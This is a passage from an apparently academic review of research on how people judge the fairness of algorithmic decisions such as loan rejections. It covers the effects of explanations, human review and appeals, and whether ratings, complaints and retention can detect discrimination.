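| Newman and colleagues | Other people's, or none yet | Fairness of the process and its results | Lower by 0.11 to 0.50 standard deviations in four experiments, no overall difference in the fifth |
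| Mok and colleagues | Other people's | Fairness of the predictions | Lower by 0.33 standard deviations |
| Yalcin and colleagues | Participants' own | The company | Lower after good news, with a smaller difference after bad news |
| Choi and Chao | Participants' own | Fairness and impartiality of the decision-maker | Higher after bad news, no clear difference after good news |

The best-known explanation for the conflicting findings is the type of task. In 2018, Min Kyung Lee compared decisions by algorithms and by managers. According to Mok and colleagues, the results show that people consider an algorithm less fair for tasks that involve more human qualities. That fits Newman's findings on promotions and performance reviews, but it doesn't account for all the conflicting findings. People rated the model as less fair than the analyst at predicting loan repayment, even though that task is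 a calculation. In the dispute between colleagues, the losers rated the AI as fairer than the manager, although settling a dispute seems to require an understanding of people.

Imagined stakes may exaggerate the effect of the label, because a short scenario gives participants little else to judge. University employees who were expecting changes to their personnel policies reacted less strongly to an algorithm than people who read about a fictional company did. German students who received real course topics gave the same fairness ratings whether they thought a lecturer or an AI had allocated the topics. But real stakes don't always remove the effect. The students who prepared for a video interview rated the human evaluator half a standard deviation fairer when they knew what the evaluation covered. The students who had to do more practice rounds rated the AI as fairer than the assistant.

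Attitudes may have shifted in favor of AI between Newman and colleagues' 2020 paper and Choi and Chao's 2024 paper, but the publication dates are weak evidence of this. Choi and Chao had already presented their finding of an advantage for AI after bad news by May 2021, before Mok and colleagues published the opposite result for observers. *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 study of how junior high school students respond to decisions, still describes the evidence as mixed. The studies also described the machine differently, which makes it hard to isolate any change over time. Mok's participants judged a "statistical model", Newman's an "algorithm" and Choi and Chao's an "Artificial Intelligence system", and people may not expect the same abilities from all three. The belief that a machine can't weigh personal qualities may also weaken as people get used to AI that can discuss them.

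It probably matters more who receives the outcome. People who judge a decision about others have no loss of their own to explain and no reason to suspect that the decider held a grudge against them. This may be why Newman and colleagues found that the algorithm's disadvantage was about the same for layoffs as for promotions, but each group had only about 50 people, so they could have missed a difference.

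What people are asked to rate seems to matter most. Two of Choi and Chao's three questions concern impartiality, and machines rate well on that even among people who don't want them to decide. *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (Claudy, Aquino and Graso, 2022) found that people considered AI more impartial than human decision-makers but still preferred a human to allocate scarce resources. The preference reversed when the researchers drew attention to possible human bias. Newman's questions concern whether the process and its results are fair, so ratings can also reflect complaints about what a machine overlooks. A rejected applicant may believe that the bank's system has no prejudice against her but ignored the illness that made her miss two payments. She could then rate the system above a loan officer on Choi and Chao's questions and below one on Newman's.

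## Whether explanations, human review and appeals soften a rejection

The applicant whose illness made her miss two payments might accept her rejection more readily if the bank gave her a reason, had an employee check the decision or let her appeal. Where European Union law allows fully automated decisions, it already gives people the right to have a human intervene, to give their point of view and to contest the result. The hope that such rules will soften a rejection rests on the fair process effect, the finding that people accept an unfavorable outcome more readily when they think the procedure was fair.

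Softening a rejection is not the same as weakening the outcome favorability bias. Suppose rejected applicants rate the bank's system at 3 on a 7-point scale and approved applicants rate it at 5. If an explanation raises both ratings by half a point, it softens the rejection, but the gap between the two groups is still two points. If it raises only the rejected applicants' rating, the gap falls to 1.5. In general,

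narrowing of the gap = (gain among rejected people) − (gain among approved people)

A researcher who shows participants only rejections can measure how much an explanation, human review or an appeal raises perceived fairness among rejected people, but not the gap between their ratings and those of accepted people. Most experiments on algorithms have this design, whereas the older research on human decisions usually compared good and bad outcomes.

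### Fair procedures in human decisions

*An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) reviews 45 independent samples of people who had faced layoffs, court arbitration, exams and other decisions. In the most common pattern, a fair procedure improved people's reactions a lot when the outcome was bad and only a little when it was good. People reacted worst when a bad outcome followed an unfair procedure.

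One of the studies concerned a year-long pay freeze at a manufacturing plant. Half of the 173 employees attended workshops that explained why management had imposed the freeze and how it had considered their concerns. Greater financial hardship went with less trust in management among the employees who had not attended, but not among those who had. Another study surveyed 106 authors who had submitted articles to the *Journal of Applied Psychology*. How well the journal had explained its decision mattered more to how fair they found the outcome when it had rejected their article than when it had invited a revision.

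The review shows that the pattern is common but doesn't measure how strong it is. Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not combine the results into an average effect, because the studies measured reactions as different as theft, self-reported commitment and job performance. Their table lists only studies that found an interaction on at least one main measure. In one of these, a study of 79 employees disciplined by a supervisor, only five of 18 possible interactions were statistically significant. A footnote lists five studies that found no interaction on their main measures and three that found the opposite pattern on some measure. The review also treats unwelcome and undeserved outcomes as one variable, so some of the evidence concerns people who had good reason to complain about the result itself.

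Winners' high satisfaction doesn't seem to fully explain why a fair procedure raises their ratings less than losers'. In a simulated trial, winners rated even an unfair procedure 8.83 out of 9 on one measure, which left almost no room for a fair one to score higher. But on other measures in the same experiment their ratings were only about 5, and the difference still appeared. Brockner and Wiesenfeld found that ratings were rarely near the top of the scale.

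Four theories offer reasons why a fair procedure may soften a rejection. Robert Folger's referent cognitions theory holds that people resent a bad outcome when they can easily imagine a better one and the procedure gives them no good reason why they didn't get it. Under the self-interest account, a fair procedure leads people to expect better outcomes in the future, so the current loss matters less to them. Group value theory holds that fair treatment shows people that their group respects them, so they depend less on the material result. Attribution theorists argue that people who lose look for a cause and can find one in an unfair procedure.

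These explanations lead to different predictions about algorithmic decisions. A woman who applies to a bank once has little ongoing relationship with it and may not care whether it respects her, so the self-interest and group value accounts predict that a fair procedure will do little to comfort her. But she will still ask why she was rejected and whether she should have been approved. The pattern also appears in laboratory experiments, where participants have no lasting relationship with the researcher, which suggests that it does not depend on one. Brockner and Wiesenfeld think people look for explanations mainly when an event is negative or unexpected. If so, fair procedures should make less difference to applicants who expected to be rejected.

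The effect of information about a procedure also depends on when people receive it. In four experiments with 324 Dutch students, Kees van den Bos and colleagues told participants how accurately someone had assessed them, either before or after announcing the result. Learning that the assessment was accurate improved reactions to a bad result in both cases, but less when participants learned this after the result. A bank's explanation usually arrives with the rejection or after it.

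Fair procedures can also make people who lose think less of themselves. Brockner and colleagues asked 276 police officers to recall an encounter with another officer. Those who remembered a better outcome had higher self-esteem, but only if they thought the other officer had treated them fairly. Outcome and procedure together explained only 3% of the variation in self-esteem, and a survey can't establish cause, but the finding fits the results of several earlier experiments. A good explanation may therefore improve a rejected applicant's opinion of the bank while lowering her opinion of herself, and a bank that only surveys customers about its system would not notice.

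### Explaining a disappointing result

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) is one of the few studies of explanations with something real at stake, and it was prompted by students' complaints about an algorithm. According to WARC, a marketing information service, a professor told his class in 2014 that he would use an algorithm to correct for differences between the teaching assistants who marked their work, and many students complained. One of the students, René Kizilcec, later ran an experiment with 103 people on Coursera, an online course platform where students grade one another's essays. He varied how much they learned about the algorithm that calculated their grade.

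Students who received a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they had received an explanation of the procedure. With the explanation, their trust no longer depended on how far the grade fell short. But when the explanation also included more information about the outcome, disappointed students again trusted the system less. The amount of information made no difference to students who got the grade they expected, so explaining the procedure narrowed the gap in trust by raising it only among disappointed students, as the fair process effect predicts.

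The evidence is limited because Kizilcec measured trust rather than fairness, and could randomize the explanations but not who was disappointed. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 34 students, which is too few to rule out a correlation of up to about 0.3 between disappointment and trust in any group where none appeared. Still, these students had received a real grade and read an explanation of how the algorithm calculated it, which may be why information helped them when it had not clearly helped on Mechanical Turk or in the German allocation experiment.

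### How much information, and of what kind

In *There Is Not Enough Information*, Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) studied informational fairness, the dimension of fairness that concerns explanations. People rated it higher when they received more information about a loan decision, but a list of only the factors the system considered was rated no better than no explanation.

A rise in informational fairness doesn't necessarily mean that people think the decision itself is fairer. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) measures informational fairness by asking respondents whether the system "explains decision-making procedures thoroughly" and whether they received enough information to judge if those procedures are fair. People who have just read a longer explanation should agree more, and they might agree just as much after reading a misleading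 one.

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) used four similar questions in an experiment with 267 people. Participants read about Kim, a fictional customer whose bank had refused a loan for a house or a holiday. Everyone saw which facts the bank had requested, such as income and credit score. Half also learned how much each fact had counted and what Kim would have had to change to get the loan. The researchers chose this combination because 43% of the 58 people in an earlier survey had preferred it, more than any other type of explanation.

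The explanation accounted for 22% of the variation in informational fairness that the other factors in the experiment left unexplained. It had the strongest effect on ratings of whether the bank had been thorough (29%) and the weakest on ratings of whether Kim would understand how the bank had decided (7%). Participants who knew less about AI gained more from the explanation. But a one-point increase in informational fairness went with an increase of only 0.27 points in overall fairness, compared with 0.87 points for a one-point increase in procedural fairness. Yurrita and colleagues did not set out to test whether the explanation directly raised overall fairness.

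Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, asked about the fairness of the decision itself. Their 4,250 participants matched the German population in age, gender and education. Each read three official letters, which refused an asylum seeker's request to move closer to his sister, a mother's application for a bilingual daycare place and a student's application for a master's program in psychology. The letters either had an official's signature or stated that a machine had decided without human involvement. The researchers also varied the reasons in the letters. Participants rated the decision and the applicant's treatment from 1 to 7, and the table shows the average of the two ratings:

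| Content of the letter | Official decided | Machine decided | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 3.22 | 2.66 | 0.56 |
| Refusal "based on the applicable regulations" | 3.63 | 2.94 | 0.69 |
| General rule for such decisions | 3.60 | 3.13 | 0.47 |
| General rule applied to the applicant's case | 4.01 | 3.82 | 0.19 |

Explaining how the rule applied to the applicant's case raised the rating by 0.79 points when an official had decided and by 1.16 points when a machine had. The explanation therefore softened the refusal and narrowed the gap between ratings of machine and official decisions. Even with the best letters, ratings only reached the middle of the scale. The reference to regulations gave applicants no information about their case but still raised ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points.

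Some letters explained an individual decision by stating its cause, for example that the chosen daycare centers had no places left. Others described what would have changed the result, for example that the mother might have received an offer if she had considered centers farther away. On average, participants rated the two kinds of explanation as equally fair. In the daycare case, however, they rated the statement of the cause as fairer, perhaps because the other explanation seemed to blame the mother for wanting a place near her home.

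*Perceptions of Fairness and Trustworthiness Based on Explanations* (2022) reports that when 200 participants read identical, thorough explanations for decisions by a person and by an automated system, they rated the system as fairer. This preference came from participants who knew more about AI, while the others rated the two about the same. Since everyone received a thorough explanation, the experiment can't show whether the explanation caused the preference.

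### When an explanation gives people a reason to object

An explanation may change fairness ratings because giving one shows the applicant respect, but also because of its content. In Henning and Langenbach's study, the student had only 8 of the required 10 credit points in biological psychology. Participants who learned this could see that the university had followed its own rule. If the explanation had revealed a mistake, they would have had less reason to approve of the decision.

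The letter that gave the student only the general rule mentioned a cutoff grade of 2.10. She had a 1.90, which is better, since lower grades are better in Germany. The letter didn't say that she was missing credit points, so readers could easily conclude that she qualified. It raised ratings by only about 0.17 points on average, compared with 0.51 for the vague reference to regulations. Henning and Langenbach suggest that the rule was too long to take in, but it may also have given readers grounds to think the refusal was wrong.

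More information can also lower fairness ratings when a system is biased. In a Mechanical Turk study, unequal error rates seemed to lower ratings more when the organization published details of its algorithm. Yurrita and colleagues note that people in Schoeffer's study rated informational fairness higher when they learned more, but also began to question how the system used different factors. If a bank clearly explains a questionable rule, people may rate the explanation more highly but think less of the rule.

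### Who reviews the decision, and how often

Human review had no detectable effect on procedural fairness in the experiment about Kim's loan. The data were about seven times as likely if review made no difference as if it did. In exploratory results, review slightly lowered ratings of how consistent and unbiased the process was. Yet when participants could comment in their own words, 75 of the 267 asked for more human involvement, whether or not their version of the process already included some.

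The review they read about was limited. A bank employee checked a decision only when the algorithm's confidence was low, so the algorithm would have decided most cases alone. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, compared limited and thorough review. They asked 1,598 American workers on Mechanical Turk about procedures for deciding where police should search people for weapons, which students a school should admit and where refugees should live. Participants rated fairness and expected accuracy from 1 to 7:

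| Who analyzes the case | Fairness | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, and always an official too | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Official only | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Algorithm, and sometimes an official too | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Algorithm only | 4.64 | 4.83 |

Compared with the algorithm alone, consistent human review raised fairness by 0.56 points and occasional review by 0.20. There is little conflict with the loan experiment, because it could easily have missed an improvement of 0.20. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach assume a standard deviation of 1.55 to calculate the smallest effect their study could detect. With the same spread and about 133 people in each group, the loan experiment would have had a margin of error of roughly 0.37 points.

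Expected accuracy explained much of why people preferred an algorithm with consistent review to an official working alone. They apparently thought two analyses were better than one. But it did not explain why they rated an algorithm deciding alone below the official, because the gap stayed about the same when the researchers adjusted for expected accuracy. People therefore seem to want a person to have the final say even if the person makes no fewer mistakes.

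Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gave the human a larger role and found a larger effect. Their 223 participants read about a city that used AI to detect illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the AI decided whether to send the owner a warning. In the other, the AI only flagged suspicious addresses, and a civil servant decided each case. Participants rated the process with the civil servant about 1.25 points fairer on a 7-point scale.

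The researchers suggest two reasons why they found an effect where others had not. One is that the civil servant made the decision instead of supervising a machine. The other is that participants answered 17 questions about the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity before rating fairness, which may have drawn their attention to the only difference between the two versions. The 1.25-point effect may therefore overstate how much people would notice a human decision-maker in practice.

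Ratings of ability and integrity predicted fairness ratings, but ratings of benevolence did not after the researchers controlled for the other two. Participants rated the process with the civil servant below neutral on benevolence, though higher than the AI alone. They seem to have valued the civil servant more for sound judgment than for kindness. An applicant who wants the bank to consider her illness may also be asking for sound judgment, since a reviewer who knew about the illness could predict more accurately whether she would repay.

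### Appeals and control over the result

In the loan experiment, appeals raised procedural fairness more than human review did. Some participants read that Kim could not contest a rejection. Others read that Kim could object and send more information, which would be assessed in the same way as before. A third group read that Kim could ask a new person to decide again from the original information. Both kinds of appeal raised procedural fairness about equally. Whether appeals were available accounted for 14% of the variation left unexplained by the other factors.

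Much of this improvement came from a question about whether Kim could have the decision corrected, where the figure was 46%. As with explanations, this question comes close to testing whether participants had noticed the change. Ratings of whether Kim had a voice in the process are more informative. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rose from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 with the chance to object and −0.65 with a new decision-maker. Ratings of Kim's influence over the result rose from −1.69 to −1.21 and −1.30, respectively, but even with an appeal, participants thought Kim had little say.

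Appeals do not always help, however. In an earlier experiment by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Yurrita and colleagues, none of several appeal designs improved perceived fairness. How much an appeal helps may depend on whether people feel able to use it. In interviews for *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025), people's capacity to contest a decision depended on their dealings with officials and third parties, which a form on a website does not offer.

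An appeal mostly gives people control over the process, such as the chance to present evidence, rather than the decision itself. In a 2019 laboratory study, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tested control over the decision with groups that used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. They explained the algorithm's standard of fairness and how it had divided the goods, then let each group adjust the allocation together.

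Explaining the standard did not raise perceived fairness on its own, and explaining the allocation raised it for some people and lowered it for others. Perceived fairness rose consistently when the group could adjust the allocation. Lee and colleagues attribute this partly to people realizing that any division has limits, and partly to people moving goods to those who wanted them more. The second reason makes the result harder to interpret, because a person who trades for something she prefers also gets a more favorable outcome. The method also suits roommates better than banks, because a bank can't let rejected applicants change its decision.

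### Whether these measures narrow the gap

Few of the experiments on algorithms can show whether a measure weakens the outcome favorability bias:

| Study | Outcomes in the study | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Kizilcec | Participants' own grades, as expected or lower | Explanation removed the gap in trust, but more information brought it back |
| Wang and colleagues | Participants' own result, pass or fail | No reliable change from publishing details or from staff review |
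| Esch and colleagues, on allocations | Participants' own hypothetical result, preferred or not | No change from explanations |
| Henning and Langenbach | Other people's refusals | Not tested |
| Yurrita and colleagues, on loans | Another person's rejection | Not tested |
| Yurrita and colleagues, on rentals | Another person's warning | Not tested |
| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach | None | Not tested |

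In the loan and rental experiments, the researchers deliberately wrote about other people's outcomes to keep the outcome favorability bias from obscuring the effects they wanted to measure. This makes sense for comparing explanations or kinds of review, but it means that no participant had lost anything. An applicant who is angry about her own rejection may not read the explanation as calmly as a participant who reads about Kim.

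Testing the gap also takes more participants. Suppose a study divides N people equally between approval and rejection, and between having an explanation and not having one. If ratings have a standard deviation of σ, then

standard error of the average effect of the explanation = 2σ/√N

standard error of the narrowing of the gap = 4σ/√N

When a study estimates how much an explanation narrows the gap in perceived fairness between accepted and rejected people, the margin of error is twice as large as for the gap itself, so equal precision requires four times as many participants. With 267 participants and a standard deviation of 1.55, the margin would be about 0.74 points, so an explanation could narrow the gap by half a point without the study detecting it. This may be why some experiments found no change, though it explains the German allocation experiment less easily, because each of its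 929 participants experienced both good and bad outcomes.

The algorithm experiments also changed the procedure less than many of the older studies did. In one experiment from Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review, some participants in a simulated trial learned that the judge was friendly with the other side's lawyer. Other experiments compared accurate with inaccurate tests, or relevant with arbitrary reasons for denying a promotion. In these older studies, losing had a larger effect when the procedure was plainly unfair. Most of the algorithm experiments compared an explained procedure with an unexplained one, or an automated decision with one that a person sometimes checked. Participants who received no explanation had no particular reason to think they had been cheated, so an explanation had less suspicion to remove.

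## What user ratings and behavior reveal about a system's fairness

A bank that wants to know whether its system is fair may survey its applicants, count their complaints and see who applies again, rather than run an experiment. Companies already rely on this kind of evidence. In interviews for *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018), people who work on commercial products often described their fairness checks as reactive and focused on specific customer complaints. Wang and colleagues warn that anyone who evaluates an algorithm through user feedback has to measure or model the outcome favorability bias. This is difficult because the most obvious correction also removes the signs of real discrimination.

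### A simple model of ratings

The following model is only an illustration. It borrows the two effects that Wang and colleagues estimated on Mechanical Turk and assumes that nothing else influences ratings:

rating = baseline + 1.03 × (favorable outcome) − 0.40 × (visible group bias)

Each variable is 1 or 0, so the average rating of a system that approves a share *a* of its applicants is the baseline plus 1.03*a*, minus 0.40 if applicants can see that it is biased. A biased system can therefore match an unbiased system's average rating if its approval rate is about 38 percentage points higher (0.396/1.034, using the unrounded coefficients). For example, an unbiased system that approves 40% of applicants and a biased one that approves 78% would look equally fair in a survey.

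The 38-point figure depends on how much people mind the bias. It would be about 90 points for the Mechanical Turk workers who thought an outside company had built the algorithm. But in the model, bias counts against a system only if people can see it. Most applicants never see a table of error rates, and without one, a biased system can match an unbiased one without a higher approval rate.

### Correcting for the outcome

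The bank described earlier approves 62 of 100 applicants in group A and 41 of 100 in group B. If applicants respond only to their own outcome, group B's average rating is 0.22 points lower (0.21 × 1.034), even though the system satisfies equalized odds. The gap exists only because fewer people in group B would repay.

Suppose the bank then starts to discriminate, approving only 50% of the qualified applicants in group B instead of 90%. Approvals in group B fall from 41 to 29, and the rating gap grows to 0.34 points.

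| Group A's average rating minus group B's | Equalized odds | Discrimination against B |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Only applicants with the same outcome | 0 | 0 |
| Only qualified applicants | 0 | 0.41 |
| Only unqualified applicants | 0 | 0 |

An analyst who knows about the outcome favorability bias might compare approved applicants only with each other, and rejected applicants only with each other. This correctly removes the 0.22-point gap, which was a false alarm, but it also removes the 0.34-point gap, part of which was real. The bank discriminates by rejecting people, so holding rejection constant hides the discrimination. In the same way, comparing only men and women with equal salaries could not show whether a company underpays women.

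Without the correction, the analyst would have to distinguish a gap of 0.34 from a gap of 0.22. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, as on Mechanical Turk, a reliable test would need about 4,600 people from each group before the change and another 4,600 from each group after it.

The model may understate how much ratings reveal about discrimination, since rejected applicants who know they would have repaid may be angrier than those who know they wouldn't. Suppose being wrongly rejected lowers a rating by another point. Under equalized odds, 6 of the 38 rejected applicants in group A and 3 of the 59 in group B are qualified, so rejected applicants in group B give ratings 0.11 points *higher* on average than those in group A. After the bank starts to discriminate, 15 of the 71 rejected applicants in group B are qualified, and the group's rejected applicants give ratings 0.05 points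 lower on average than group A's, which is a very small sign of the discrimination.

### Evidence that can separate the two cases

As the table shows, ratings reveal discrimination when comparing applicants with the same qualifications, but not when comparing applicants with the same outcome. Qualified applicants' ratings differ between groups by 0.41 points under discrimination and not at all under equalized odds. However, a bank that knows who is qualified can detect the bias by computing approval rates, so the ratings would only show how people feel about it.

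The bank could also survey people before they learn their result, but their expectations could still affect their ratings. On Mechanical Turk, people who expected to pass rated fairness about 0.66 points higher. If 62% of group A and 41% of group B expected approval, that difference alone would make group B's average about 0.14 points lower. An early survey also can't detect discrimination that applicants have not yet experienced or heard about. It is more useful for learning whether people accept the rules the bank has described. By asking the same people again afterwards, the bank could estimate the effect of the outcome on its own applicants instead of relying on the Mechanical Turk figure.

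Raters who have no application under review have no personal outcome to react to. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a fairness assessment tool to 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. Most of them correctly identified the most disadvantaged group. Time spent on the task was the only significant predictor of success, and the researchers recommend adding comprehension checks to such tools before people use them for important decisions. Uninvolved raters can help decide which disparities are acceptable, but they need someone else to measure them.

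Wang and colleagues suggest showing people what an algorithm would decide about them. They give the example of a 2017 *New York Times* feature that let readers test themselves against a proposed formula for legal immigration. This might make readers more sympathetic to the people affected, but it would also give every rater a personal outcome that could sway their rating.

Appeals can provide better evidence if someone checks whether each rejection was a mistake. Suppose every rejected applicant appeals and the reviewers are always right. Under equalized odds, they overturn 16% of rejections in group A and 5% in group B, which makes the system look harsher on group A. Under discrimination, they overturn 16% and 21%. That difference looks small, but the bank is rejecting 10% of qualified people in group A and 50% in group B.

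The problem is the denominator. The bank should divide the overturned rejections by the number of qualified applicants, which includes both the people wrongly rejected and those who were approved and repaid. This gives an error rate of 6/(54 + 6), or 10%, for group A and 15/(15 + 15), or 50%, for group B under discrimination. The method still depends on who appeals. If only five of the 15 wrongly rejected people in group B appealed, the bank would calculate an error rate of 25% for that group. Reviewing a random sample of rejections would avoid this problem, but the reviewers might still share the system's bias.

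### What complaints can show

When reviewers can't check every case, a bank may still learn something from who complains. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that runs as complaints arrive and flags a group when its share of complaints is more than β times its share of applicants, where β is a chosen factor.

Overrepresentation alone doesn't prove that the system harms a group more often, since some groups may simply complain more. Dai and colleagues therefore count how many complaints a group makes for each person actually harmed. If this ratio is at most *b* times the average for all applicants, then

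group's rate of harm / average rate of harm ≥ β / b

For example, suppose a group makes 1.75 times as many complaints per member as the average for all applicants. If it makes at most 1.25 times the average number of complaints per harm, the system harms its members at least 1.4 times as often as the average applicant (1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4).

The outcome favorability bias makes *b* hard to guess. Suppose everyone the bank rejects complains, and harm means the rejection of a qualified applicant. Group B is half of the applicants:

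| | Equalized odds | Discrimination against B |
|---|---|---|
| Group B's share of complaints if every rejected person complains | 61% | 65% |
| Group B's share of complaints if only wrongly rejected people complain | 33% | 71% |
| Group B's rate of harm relative to the average applicant | 0.67 | 1.43 |

Under equalized odds, group B makes 1.22 times its proportionate share of complaints, although its members are less likely than average to be qualified and rejected. An analyst who assumed that both groups complain equally often per wrongful rejection would mistakenly conclude that group B is wrongly rejected more often than average. Compared with equalized odds, discrimination raises group B's share of complaints by only four percentage points, whereas the share would more than double if only wrongly rejected people complained.

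Dai and colleagues simulated complaints using 2019 records from three large American mortgage lenders. Reporters at The Markup had found racial disparities in these records even among applicants with similar finances. The researchers defined harm as being refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and compared 115 groups by race, sex and age. In one simulation, where every refused applicant complained and β was set at 1.2, one version of the test needed an average of 519 complaints to flag its first group. The groups it flagged suffered harm 1.65 times as often as average.

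The result was similar when applicants in the worst financial health complained most. Complaints were still useful because groups with many refusals overall also tended to have many refusals of financially healthy applicants. But with the same unhelpful pattern of complaints, the groups flagged by a quicker version of the test (β = 1.6) suffered harm only 1.05 times as often as average.

### Who keeps applying

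A company could watch whether people keep using its system instead of asking for their opinion. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Fairness Perceptions and Retention in Repeated Interactions*, Gemalmaz and Yin (2022) tested whether people leave a biased system. Participants played small business owners in a "red" or "blue" group and could apply for up to ten loans. Each application cost 50 coins, each approval paid 100, and participants received their remaining coins as a cash bonus. On average, applying made money only for participants with more than a 50% chance of approval.

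The first experiment had 809 participants. The unbiased system approved 70% of applications from people with high credit scores and 30% from people with low ones. The biased system approved 90% and 40% in the red group, but 50% and 20% in the blue group. After every round, participants saw how the system had treated both groups.

Across all participants, bias had no detectable effect on fairness ratings or on how long people stayed. But compared with participants under the unbiased system, the disfavored group rated the system's fairness 0.68 points lower on a scale from 6 to 30 and applied in 0.69 fewer rounds. The favored group rated it 0.57 points higher and applied in 0.58 more rounds, though these increases could be due to chance. A company that looked only at overall averages would have missed the difference between the groups.

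In the first experiment, the favored group had better chances than both the other group and what it would have had under the unbiased system. The second experiment, with 636 participants, separated these two advantages. Everyone belonged to the red group and had the same 70% or 30% chance of approval, while the blue group's chances were better, worse or equal. People stayed about equally long in all three versions. When Gemalmaz and Yin combined the experiments, how long people stayed depended largely on their own chances. People whose chance of approval was 40 percentage points higher stayed about 1.5 rounds longer.

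If the bank's applicants behaved the same way, members of group A would stay about 0.8 rounds longer than members of group B under equalized odds, and about 1.2 rounds longer under discrimination. Retention, the tendency to keep using a system, therefore has the same weakness as ratings, because it differs between groups even when the system satisfies equalized odds, and discrimination only makes the difference somewhat larger.

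In the second experiment, participants gave their highest fairness ratings to the system that favored the *other* group. That system also had the highest overall approval rate, about 57.5% compared with 50% under the unbiased system. Some participants said it was fair because most people with high scores got loans, or because people with low scores still had a chance. In the combined data, fairness ratings were about one point higher for each ten-percentage-point increase in the overall approval rate. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people may rate a system as fairer when it approves more applicants overall, as well as when it benefits them personally.

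In the first experiment, members of the favored group with the lowest credit scores, who least deserved a loan by the game's own standard, rated the biased system about two points fairer than similar people rated the unbiased one. This advantage shrank by about a quarter of a point with each of the 11 steps up in credit score.

### Unfair but still worth using

In real life, rejected people can often improve their chances before they apply again. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (Gemalmaz and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments that included this option, with 368, 713 and 416 participants. Before each application, participants could pay five coins to try to raise their credit score. The biased system's approval rate for the favored group was 20 percentage points higher than for the other group at every credit level.

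The second experiment had two versions. In one, low scores were easier to raise than high scores, and in the other they were harder. The third experiment used participants' own gender as the group, and the biased system favored men. The table compares people in the disfavored group with people under the unbiased system:

| Experiment | Change in fairness rating (95% interval) | Change in rounds applied (95% interval) |
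|---|---|---|
| First | −1.41 (−2.78 to −0.11) | 0.08 (−0.88 to 1.01) |
| Second, low scores easier to raise | −0.63 (−1.94 to 0.61) | −0.79 (−1.78 to 0.19) |
| Second, low scores harder to raise | −2.14 (−3.35 to −0.89) | 0.12 (−0.70 to 0.97) |
| Third, by gender | −1.38 (−2.65 to −0.16) | 0.18 (−0.80 to 1.08) |

Bias lowered the disfavored group's fairness ratings in three of four comparisons, but had no reliable effect on how often people applied or tried to improve their scores. Women rated a bank that openly favored men as less fair than an unbiased bank, but they kept applying to it. Men did not rate the biased bank as less fair.

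The four estimates show no reliable effect on rounds applied, but each interval still includes the drop of 0.69 that the researchers had found in 2022. Pooling the estimates gives a drop of less than 0.1 rounds, with a margin of error of about half a round. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

Gemalmaz and Yin suggest that the chance to improve made people think more about what they could earn than about fairness. Someone who calls the system unfair may still do better by applying than by leaving with nothing. Participants also had no other bank to go to, and perceived fairness might affect retention more when lenders compete. The researchers warn companies not to treat equal engagement across groups as a sign that a model is fair. They also suggest that advice on how to qualify could keep users from leaving while a company fixes a biased model, but the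 same advice could help the company keep its customers even if it never fixes the model.

Fair treatment doesn't guarantee that users stay on a platform. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026), a paper on platforms that match users with one another, argues that giving users a fair share of exposure helps retention only when that share happens to be what they need to stay. It calls fairness "at best, a heuristic proxy for retention."

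### When dissatisfied people disappear from the data

If rejected people do leave, later surveys miss their opinions. Suppose the bank surveys all 200 applicants and later surveys only those who remain after everyone it rejected has gone elsewhere. In the rating model, the average rating rises from 0.53 to 1.03 points above the baseline, even though the system has not changed. Group B's share of the people surveyed also falls from 50% to 40%.

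Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulated this process over five rounds of lending in *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*. Each simulated applicant could see the results of ten others, eight of them from the same group. Applicants left over perceived unfairness if the bank rejected them twice in a row even though they could repay, or if it rejected them while their group was doing worse than the other among the people they could see. Applicants who would have defaulted also left if the bank rejected them.

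| Constraint on the bank | Gap in retention, round 2 | Gap in retention, round 5 | Long-term unfairness, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 points | 14.0 points | 0.244 |
| Demographic parity | 9.4 points | 2.8 points | 0.610 |
| Equal opportunity | 4.2 points | 3.6 points | 0.329 |
| Long-term counterfactual fairness | 0.8 points | 1.6 points | 0.053 |

The last constraint requires that an applicant's future chance of approval be the same as if they belonged to the other group. The unfairness score measures how far the groups' outcomes diverge over time, where zero is perfectly fair. Without a constraint, the disadvantaged group left much faster. The bank then had a better unfairness score than in a version of the simulation where everybody had to stay, because many of the people it treated worst were no longer in the data (survivorship bias).

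Equal retention did not guarantee fairness either. By the fifth round, demographic parity had nearly closed the retention gap but had the worst unfairness score. Long-term counterfactual fairness did well on both measures, but under it the bank's predictions were right 68% of the time, compared with 73% without a constraint.

A simulation can show what happens if people leave for these reasons, but not whether they do. Gemalmaz and Yin's participants mostly responded to their own prospects, whereas Dankloff and colleagues wrote rules that make applicants react to how their group is treated. The simulated applicants also know for certain whether they can repay, and the rule that removes correctly rejected people may explain some of the difference in retention. The data are synthetic, and the researchers have not yet tested other network sizes or mixtures of groups.

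### Learning a fairness criterion from people

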